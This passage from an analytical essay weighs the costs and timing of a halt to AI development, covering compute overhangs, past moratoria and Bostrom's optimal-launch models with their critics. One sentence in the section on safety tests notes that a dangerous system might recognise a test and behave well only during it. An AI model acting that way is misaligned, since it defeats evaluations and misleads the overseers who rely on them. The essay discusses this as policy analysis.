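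The economic objection to a halt is likely to get stronger with time. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that once AI drives most innovation, stopping it will mean stopping nearly all growth, and compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. A commenter on the post expects growth to exceed 5% a year even if AI stayed at its 2027 level, because companies would keep finding uses for it, such as in robotics. That figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound as long as a halt leaves existing models running. The more immediate danger is a slump in investment. Bostrom fears that people who have lost hope of growth would see politics as a fight over fixed resources, which would also make international agreements harder to keep.

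Every halt prolongs exposure to other dangers, including those from AI that already exists. Carlsmith notes that the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise as AI spreads the necessary skills, and that this is a reason to halt before AI has those skills. Existing AI could help build defences during a halt. He also doubts that the world would become safe immediately after superintelligence arrives, so a delay would give up less safety than it seems to.

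### When a halt ends

The size of a compute overhang depends on how much chips and methods improve while training is stopped. At the combined twelvefold yearly gain given earlier, the largest possible run becomes 144 times as powerful over two years. Without a halt, developers would make that increase in several steps, but after a two-year halt they might make it in one.

| What happens during and after a two-year halt | First step after the halt |
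|---|---|
| Chips and methods keep improving at the full rate | 144-fold |
| Only methods improve, at the full rate | 9-fold |
| Only methods improve, at half the rate | 3-fold |
| Chips and methods improve at the full rate, but the limit then rises 12-fold a year | 12-fold |

The first row is an upper limit, since companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips for them. Even then, AI ends up no more capable than it would have been without the halt, and reaches that level later. The harm is that the intermediate models never get built, so engineers can't find faults in them and society can't learn to live with them. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps like this. Someone who agrees should worry a great deal about the overhang, while someone who expects even gradual progress to end badly should worry more about having too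 little time for research.

Governments can prevent the jump in two ways. They can restrict chips and research as well as training, which keeps the overhang small but makes the halt harder to enforce. Or they can lift the limit in steps, with tests at each step, as in the last row. Carlsmith prefers a system of this kind to a single pause after which the race resumes. The limits would stay in place, and developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability.

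Within one country this is fairly straightforward, because a regulator can see a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. It is much harder between the United States and China. An international body that judged an American model would need to see how it works, and the US government would assume that any Chinese staff would pass on the methods, which could help secret programmes. Carlsmith considers this one of the main obstacles to an international agreement that allows development to resume. The countries could share everything, but the leader would lose its advantage in methods. They could also postpone the question and ban further progress, but they would risk having no agreed way to restart.

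Fear of an overhang has also led some people to argue for getting as much capability as possible out of AI now, so that no unused capability can build up. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that early progress compounds, so a small acceleration today could bring lethal AI forward by much more, and safety researchers have to finish before it arrives. The risk of an overhang is a poor reason to speed up before a halt, though it does make it important to plan how the halt will end.

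### When a halt comes too early or a campaign fails

If governments stop AI development for six months and nothing alarming turns up, people may decide that the halt was pointless and refuse to support another when the danger is real. Those who expect this often think that public patience is limited and that campaigners should save it for when a halt would be most useful.

Grace thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Many people think a pause is impossible and so don't support one, and a first pause would show them that it can be done. It would also create the procedures needed, so governments wouldn't be trying them for the first time in an emergency. Nobody can tell exactly how dangerous each new model is, so waiting for certainty means starting too late.

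Her commenters offered Covid-19 as a counterexample. Governments learned a lot about fighting a pandemic in 2020, but the measures became so unpopular that people may be less willing to accept them next time. Others answered that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a halt to large training runs. One commenter gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely, and worried most about a unilateral pause that let China catch up without making anyone safer. People will probably be more willing to accept a second halt if they think the first achieved something. If a halt has a stated purpose, such as testing inspections or finishing a safety evaluation, its supporters can point to a result even if no danger appears.

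Warnings that nobody acts on can also discredit the people who give them. The 2023 open letter is a partial test of this. No pause or catastrophe followed, yet three years later the heads of several leading companies supported slowing down. The letter may have made some people more sceptical, but it didn't prevent a more serious discussion once AI had improved. The company heads' support also makes it less likely that campaigners will unite the industry against them, although companies that support a slowdown in general may still resist binding rules.

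Campaigns can also push governments into a race by persuading them that AI is a decisive source of power. This risk was greater before governments took AI seriously. By 2026 Trump already saw AI as a race with China, so further warnings probably add little to the risk, especially if they stress that the winner may be unable to control the AI it builds.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The attacker had joined the online chat group of Pause AI, a campaign organisation, and written about 30 messages there, according to Shapira's *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*. Shapira, who belongs to Pause AI, says other members had rejected the attacker's hints about acting alone. The attack and an apparent imitation don't amount to a violent movement, but they make it easier for opponents to dismiss everyone who warns of extinction.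 Campaigners therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason to condemn violence.

### When a halt never ends

Bostrom describes two ways in which a temporary halt could go on indefinitely. People may keep putting off the launch even after deciding to go ahead. Or each generation of leaders may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and then leave the decision to successors in the same position. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases. It is most worrying when a single country or an international body controls the launch.

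In November 2026 two writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how likely a permanent halt is. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI has advanced so fast because of rapid growth in investment, which depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, it would be hard to regain, and progress would then depend on slow, steady improvements in computer chips. wolajacy therefore thinks a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", a long period without funding, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

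Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long halt is unlikely. She compares people who fear one to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations won't forget about it. She also sees no reason to assume that people today are so much more capable than their successors that they must decide now.

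Even if wolajacy is right about investment, the result would be a delay. At the current combined rate, training runs become a thousand times as powerful in just under three years. If spending stopped growing but the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years and methods kept improving threefold a year, the same increase would take five years. If methods stopped improving too, it would take 25. Improving methods also takes money, so the time needed is probably between five and 25 years. Funding for AI research fell in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, and it recovered both times.

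A political ban could last longer than a loss of investment, because it would continue even when investors wanted to return. American nuclear power shows that a stigma can hold back a profitable industry for half a century. Grace's argument is therefore stronger about permanent abandonment than about a delay of several decades. If she is right, the chance that a two-year pause becomes a century-long ban is well below the 16% limit from the worked example.

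### What happened after earlier moratoria

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no signed agreement and no inspectors. France, which wasn't taking part, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union prepared in secret and resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever tested. There were 178 nuclear tests in 1962, more than in any other year. This resembles an overhang, since weapons designers had kept working during the pause. But the failure didn't discredit limits on testing. In August 1963, less than two years after the moratorium collapsed, the three countries signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

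The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, went much better. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, after no harm had appeared. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. But the field was small and had hardly any industry, and no government expected a rival to gain power by ignoring the request.

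Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, has been paused several times. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause that lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until it had a new policy. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. During the pause, the NIH exempted about half of the roughly twenty affected projects. In 2016 it also decided that the pause did not cover coronavirus research it was funding in Wuhan, a decision critics still dispute. Privately funded and foreign work could continue throughout. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

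The gain-of-function pauses support Grace's claim that stopping once makes it easier to stop again. They also show that the definition of what has to stop matters a great deal, and that deadlines slip easily.

All these moratoria ended, but they are a poor guide to how often temporary halts become permanent, because the halts people remember as temporary tend to be the ones that ended. The international moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986 with a review due by 1990, and it is still in force. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium became part of a phase-out. However, demand for whale products had already declined, and Germany had other sources of power. Demand for AI is growing, and the United States and China are rivals, as the nuclear powers were in 1961. A halt to AI therefore seems more likely to end too soon than to last forever, unless a single authority enforces it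 everywhere.

### When restraint is worth its costs

Carlsmith first considers an ideal halt that everyone obeys and that ends at the right time. A year's delay exposes people alive today to about a 0.75% chance of dying, since roughly 60 million of eight billion die each year. It also exposes humanity to perhaps a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, each year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks a halt could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

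The same calculation counts against some advocates of a halt. Carlsmith criticises those who would stop AI even at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast that risk was falling, and those who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before resuming. Other dangers add up during a halt, so continuing it needs as much justification as starting it.

Carlsmith worries most that a halt could concentrate power. Governments might merge all AI development into one project, or a single country might use military superiority to stop everyone else. Domestic regulation carries less of this risk because a regulator doesn't have to own what it regulates. America's aviation authority, for example, doesn't build aircraft. Carlsmith's other main concern is that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries. He thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit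 that this is a real drawback.

He is less pessimistic about whether rivals could stop together. In his toy model, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, and the chance is 60% if the rival builds superintelligence first. If the rival rushes, a country does better to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 points of risk, so the country would want to hold back even without a treaty. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects of the other, and expecting a rival to rush can lead both to rush. The model fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will rush whatever the other does.

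Carlsmith concludes that governments should prepare now to restrain AI development if necessary. He expects a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts it could do so for decades. He also opposes giving up technical safety research to campaign only for a ban, because any halt will probably end and researchers need to have made progress by then.

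On his figures, a halt is worthwhile only if its side effects are small. If AI risk is 10% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, a one-year halt cuts AI risk by one percentage point but adds 0.1 points of risk from other dangers. Its side effects must then add less than 0.9 points for the halt to be worthwhile. A 5% chance that the halt gives the lead to a careless developer, whose AI risk is 30%, would add about one point and make the halt harmful. That chance is much smaller if every developer near the front takes part, or if a leader that stops alone resumes before its rivals catch up.

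## Comparing the options for people alive today

Each year that advanced AI is delayed, people die whom better medicine might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to weigh those deaths in detail against AI risk. He looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the longest and best lives.

### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine would stop ageing and everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

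If launching advanced AI kills everyone with probability x, people alive today can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97%.

Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point, rather than as a forecast. In November 2026 he called 1,200 to 1,400 years a conservative lower bound but offered no clinical evidence for it, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. With a smaller gain, from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk falls to 33%. It would be 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good as life now.

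All these limits apply to the chance that AI kills everyone. Most of the survey figures given earlier also cover permanent disempowerment, so they aren't directly comparable with the limits. Bostrom thinks people could accept a higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, since it might leave some of them alive.

### How long to wait

Few people who want a halt want it to last forever, so the more useful question is when to launch. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. In Bostrom's model these are 1/40 (2.5%) and 1/1,400. AI risk starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With a launch in year t, the average person can expect

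E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p) / m1, where p = p0 × e^(−r × t)

more years of life. The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the years that follow.

To find the best date, compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting, they gain the year itself plus r × p / m1 years from the fall in AI risk. They lose m0 × (1 − p) / m1 years, because some of them die before a launch that would have succeeded. Setting the gain equal to the loss and multiplying by m1 gives

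m1 + r × p = m0 × (1 − p)

and therefore the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

With Bostrom's numbers, the gains and losses from waiting are equal when AI risk is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or about 19%. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year gains about 75 years of expected life and loses about 18. If it is 10%, waiting gains 16 and loses 32.

In the model, the right delay is the time it takes for the risk to fall to 19%. That is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. People who run the model again each year will get a shorter delay each time, because the risk will have fallen. This answers one commenter's worry that they would get the same delay every year and never launch.

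The table gives a selection of Bostrom's results for different rates of safety progress.

| AI risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
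| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are longest when progress falls between these extremes.

Some people expect much faster safety progress than 10% a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds a model on judgments from the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed and 40% if developers must first make a case that each step is safe. The model treats the second policy as a 12-month pause. For the pause to lower the risk that much, safety research has to remove 8.3% of the later danger every month. A fall from 75% to 40% in a year is close to the 50% row of the table. But the paper derives the monthly rate from the 40% judgment, so the rate isn't independent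 evidence that safety work is that productive.

### How much ordinary death matters

m0 can include dangers other than ordinary death. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that a successful launch would end this danger. The threshold rises from 19% to 22%. Although the danger is well above the 0.2% baseline used in the earlier examples, it shortens the delay for a starting risk of 50% by less than a year and a half, from about nine years to eight.

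In Bostrom's model, the reasons to launch early come mostly from disease and old age, and war and tyranny add little. If a great-power war had a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would kill a tenth of humanity, it would add only 0.05 percentage points to m0, the yearly risk of death before launch. Tyranny matters mostly because it makes life worse, and this version of the model leaves out quality of life.

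Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. A constant 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but it also assumes that 2.5% of children die each year. Most deaths come late in life, and only about 0.75% of people die each year, which is the rate Carlsmith uses. This lower rate is the right one for a delay of a few years, because the formula for the threshold uses the share of people who die during the delay.

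The next table applies both rates, with safety work removing 10% of AI risk a year.

| Yearly risk of death before launch | Launch when AI risk falls to | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 2.5% plus 0.5% from catastrophe | 22% | None | 8.0 years |
| 0.75% (actual deaths) | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.75% plus 0.5% from catastrophe | 10% | 6.6 years | 15 years |

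The delays in the last two rows are slightly too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. Even so, for a person who cares only about people alive today and expects a 20% risk to fall by a tenth each year, the correction lengthens the best delay from eight months to around a decade. Catastrophes also matter more with the correction, though ordinary death still matters most.

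The choice of death rate also changes how much AI risk a one-year pause must remove. At the typical AI researcher's 5% estimate, the pause must remove about 47% of the risk with Bostrom's death rate, but only 13% with the actual one. The earlier figure of 3.8% was lower still because it included only the danger of catastrophe.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. He first applies discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400 years with superintelligence then count as about 33, and the 40 years without it count as 18. This lowers the acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97% to 44%.

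The second step is to assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. This favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point. Even if life became ten times as good, a 50% starting risk would still justify a delay of about four years, because a better future is also worth more effort to reach safely.

The third step accounts for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long, so Bostrom counts each extra year as worth less than the one before. He bases the size of this reduction on studies in health economics. Under this assumption, a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much.

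The table adds the steps one at a time. As before, it assumes the death rate Bostrom uses and that safety work removes 10% of AI risk a year.

| Model | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
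| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The steps largely cancel out. In the final version, the risk at launch is 18% to 21% in all three columns, so even cautious people would accept about a one-in-five chance that the launch kills them.

### Why the pause should come late

In the model so far, developers could launch today and safety progress is steady. Bostrom's next version separates the time it takes to build AGI from a deliberate pause before launching it. The pause begins with what he calls a "safety windfall", the rapid safety progress he expects once researchers have a finished AGI.

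In his examples, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year. It then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. Almost half the risk is gone after 16 months. If AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk a year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months when AI risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years when it starts at 50%.

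Bostrom also calculates the best plan if people could speed up the approach to AGI. In the 20% case, it is to get there immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come four years earlier than it otherwise would, with an AI risk of 10.5% instead of 8.2%. At Bostrom's death rate, almost 10% of people would die during those four years. At the actual rate, only about 3% would, which makes the two plans nearly equal.

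This is why he advises approaching AGI quickly and pausing briefly before launching it. He also gives a practical reason, which is that competition and technical difficulty largely determine when AGI arrives, but company leaders or officials may be able to choose what happens next.

We can learn little from the exact lengths of these pauses, because 32 of the 44 recommended pauses in Bostrom's main table for this model end exactly when one of the assumed periods of safety progress ends. If the windfall lasted three years, many of the pauses would probably be about three years long. The history of safety research gives the general idea some support, but nobody has had a finished AGI to study, so the size of the windfall is a guess.

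The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. More people would die while AGI was delayed if AI just short of AGI made the world more dangerous, and far fewer would die if medicine had already stopped ageing. For a system that is ready now, with a 50% starting risk, Bostrom calculates that the best pause is 1.3 years. It rises to 6.3 years if the death rate has already fallen to 1 in 1,400 a year, and to about 15 years if people also discount the future at only 1.5% a year.

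A fixed launch date is a crude plan, and another version of Bostrom's model uses safety tests instead. In this version, nobody knows the initial risk, and researchers test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of that risk. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing improves the outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, though in some it does so by allowing an earlier launch at slightly higher risk. The model assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well only during it, which is already doubtful for current AI systems.

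Bostrom doesn't treat any of this as a policy recommendation, partly because real pauses can backfire.

### Whose lives count for more

An average hides large differences between people with different life expectancies. By the formula, someone with ten years left to live should accept an immediate launch at any risk up to 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first person would want to wait about four months and the second almost 13 years.

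People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. By contrast, what he calls the "full cup" view holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view, the young have the most to lose, and delays should be significantly longer.

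Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but not how much anyone would value a ninth century of life.

### How much depends on very long lives

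With Bostrom's death rate before the launch and a 10% yearly fall in AI risk, the table shows that waiting can still be the best choice in his model, even outside extreme cases, if his 1,400 years is replaced with a million. A commenter had objected that Bostrom could have chosen a million years, and wrongly claimed that launching immediately would then be best in all but extreme cases.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Launch when AI risk falls to | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% |
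|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 150 years | 14% | 3.3 years | 12 years |
| 1,400 years | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| No limit | 19% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

The exact lifespan assumed after a successful launch hardly matters beyond a few centuries. But the argument for speed requires a successful launch to extend life by many decades, and soon. Bostrom notes that with AI short of AGI, new treatments would still have to go through long clinical trials and then take time to reach the whole world. He expects superintelligence to work much faster.

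The treatments also have to reach most people. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the 3,000 or so billionaires got them. The world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. The acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would be 77% if one person in ten got the treatments, and 25% if one in a hundred did. These figures come from averages, and the other 90% or 99% of people would be taking the risk without getting the treatments.

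Several commenters wanted Bostrom to estimate the chance that medical research or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) could give people long lives without superintelligence. He gave no probability. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay, but pointed out that longevity research has been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics. If a breakthrough in either is likely within a few decades, the models' estimates of the benefit of an early launch are too high for anyone young enough to live until then.

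The models also include only two outcomes, a launch that kills everyone and one that goes well. A commenter raised the possibility that AI stays under control but serves a few powerful people who keep everyone else in servitude. A very long life under such a regime could be worse than dying, so any real chance of it is a reason to delay the launch if waiting makes it less likely.

### The deal that kills 97%

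In a footnote, Bostrom says that AI risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at the launch. A commenter drew out an implication: if a 97% chance that everyone dies is acceptable in exchange for 1,400-year lives, then killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live that long should be equally acceptable. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, even though it is arguably better than the first, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

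Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The later models include some factors it omits, such as risk aversion. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that some people object to a deal in which a few live for centuries while the rest die.

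The first part of the reply is fair, but the commenter's argument also works with smaller numbers. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%, which corresponds to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is also weaker than it sounds, because developers who launch a system they believe has a 32% chance of killing everyone are doing something to other people, even though they hope no one dies.

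### Leaving out future people

When the journalist Steven Levy pointed out that extinction would also mean no more births, Bostrom said he was very concerned about that, but that this paper was about what is best for people alive now (Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes the interview). Leaving out future births matters even for people who care mainly about the living.

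The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. He also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying by itself.

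Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that past generations who followed this view would have gambled everything on small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. The simplest model does favor such gambles, since a 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 expected years, which is more than 40. Bostrom pointed out that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live in future millennia. That may be so, but most politicians would still consider human extinction a disaster, even if everyone now alive died peacefully.

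A small concern for future generations changes the best launch date a great deal, because missing the exact date given by Bostrom's model by several years only slightly reduces the life expectancy of people alive today. In the case with a 20% starting risk, launching after eight months gives them 1,121 expected years, less than a year more than launching immediately. Waiting five years gives them 1,094 and cuts AI risk to 12%. Another commenter calculated that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and AI risk at launch would be about 6%.

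### Who gets to decide

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of including a "deniability clause" by stating that he considers only existing people, which lets him present reckless conclusions and then say that he isn't recommending them. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later. Kulveit expected people to quote Bostrom's paper as a general argument for speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

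This criticism doesn't affect the calculations. Häggström's more substantial objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, and people's answers would probably depend on their age and health. But if he is right, an early launch would impose on billions of people a risk they would refuse. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

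Bostrom's surgery analogy clarifies the problem, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. When Kulveit raised this, Bostrom agreed that the patient would presumably make the final decision and said an analysis of the risks could help inform it. He expects the outcome for AI to depend on processes that are far from ideal, and is more interested in how people might influence them.

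A long halt also raises a problem of consent. An 80-year-old with heart disease hasn't agreed to wait twenty years for a cure so that younger people can be safer. But failing to develop a treatment is different from exposing someone to a new risk of death, which most people think requires much stronger consent.

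## Comparing the options for humanity's survival

On the impersonal view, humanity's survival matters far more than deaths from old age, so a launch date for advanced AI that is good for the average person alive today may be far too early for the species.

In his summary of the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He put the chance that people will be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century at more than 50% if AI never arrives. At face value, these estimates make not building AI more than twice as dangerous as building it.

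### Extinction and decline

The 50% combines two different outcomes. Alexander thought humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. Otherwise he expected stagnation, illiberal government, falling birth rates and genetic decline to impoverish the world over a few generations. Venezuela's economy shrank by more than two-thirds after 2013 and millions left, but the country still exists and could recover. A world that declined in the same way would suffer an existential catastrophe only if it never recovered. Alexander didn't say how much of the 50% was extinction, but he called synthetic biology the most likely end, which suggests at least half.

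The evidence for the rest is thin. A commenter who checked the links Alexander gave found no argument in them that progress would reverse. One was about progress slowing down. Another was about cost disease, in which faster growth in other industries raises prices in industries where productivity grows slowly. In a third, Alexander himself argued that world population would still be rising slightly in 2100 and that genetic decline would lower average intelligence very little.

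Alexander was also willing to try a regulatory or surgical pause rather than develop AI as fast as possible. He wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the chance of AI going well without adding much risk of social collapse. His figures support the second point, since a 50% risk over a century comes to only 1.4% over two years. He doubted that anyone could prevent AI for a whole century. A forecasting tool he used put its arrival at 2040, or at 2070 with drastic limits on computing power. At the same yearly rate, those thirty extra years carry a 19% risk, which is about the same as the risk he gives AI, before counting any safety progress in the meantime.

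### Existential risk from other causes

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gave more detailed estimates of the risk of existential catastrophes over the next hundred years. Hadshar compares some of them with the superforecasters' median forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Those forecasts were for extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction |
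|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | None given |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | None given |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Other man-made dangers | 2% | None given |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 3.3% | None given |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |

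Ord's figures for everything except AI add up to about 9%, or 0.09% a year. More than half of this comes from unforeseen dangers and "other man-made dangers", which include dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls both figures surprisingly high. It also suggests that even the order of magnitude may be wrong, whereas Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if every non-AI figure were three times too low, the total would be 27%, about half of Alexander's.

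The largest disagreement in the table is about engineered pandemics, the danger Alexander fears most. Ord's estimate is over 300 times the superforecasters'. His definition is broader, since it includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but this can't explain the whole gap. The superforecasters gave only a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Ord gives a permanent catastrophe from such a pathogen four times that probability, even though most people might survive the disaster the superforecasters were estimating.

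The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median forecasts for extinction from all causes of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Subtracting their medians for AI leaves roughly 3% and 0.6%, or about 0.04% and 0.008% a year, though medians don't subtract exactly. The median forecasts for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, including from AI, were 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters.

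The forecasters' record doesn't yet show which group to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters scored almost equally well on them, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

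In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord updated the estimates in words but gave no new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions scenarios now look unlikely and scientists have largely ruled out the most extreme estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon would cause. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI, and thought none of the four risks had moved far.

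Like the war forecasts, these figures come from people who expected AI to keep advancing. The risk under a halt might be lower, since AI would stop getting better at helping people make pathogens, or higher, if advanced AI would have provided better defences.

### Astronomical waste

In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that on the impersonal view, survival should come before speed, even though delay would lose so many potential lives that the case for speed looks overwhelming. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If 10^10 people could live around each one, each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

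Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can change the date of space settlement by a few decades at most. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is also the average loss from an extra percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

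Anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should choose whichever option, waiting or launching advanced AI, has the lower total risk from all causes. That may not be waiting, because although the delay itself does almost no harm, humanity remains exposed to other dangers while it lasts.

The argument also requires humanity to have a long future after the present dangers. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In the simplest version, every century carries the same risk k, and the expected number of future centuries is (1 − k) / k. That is one century if k is 50%, and about ten if k is 9%. In either case, removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one expected century, which is valuable but not astronomical.

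The stakes become astronomical only if the risk later falls close to zero. Many advocates of speed expect advanced AI to reduce it that far. If they are right, a failed launch would deprive humanity of that whole future, so their reason for building AI is also a reason to take AI risk seriously.

### A rule for how long to wait

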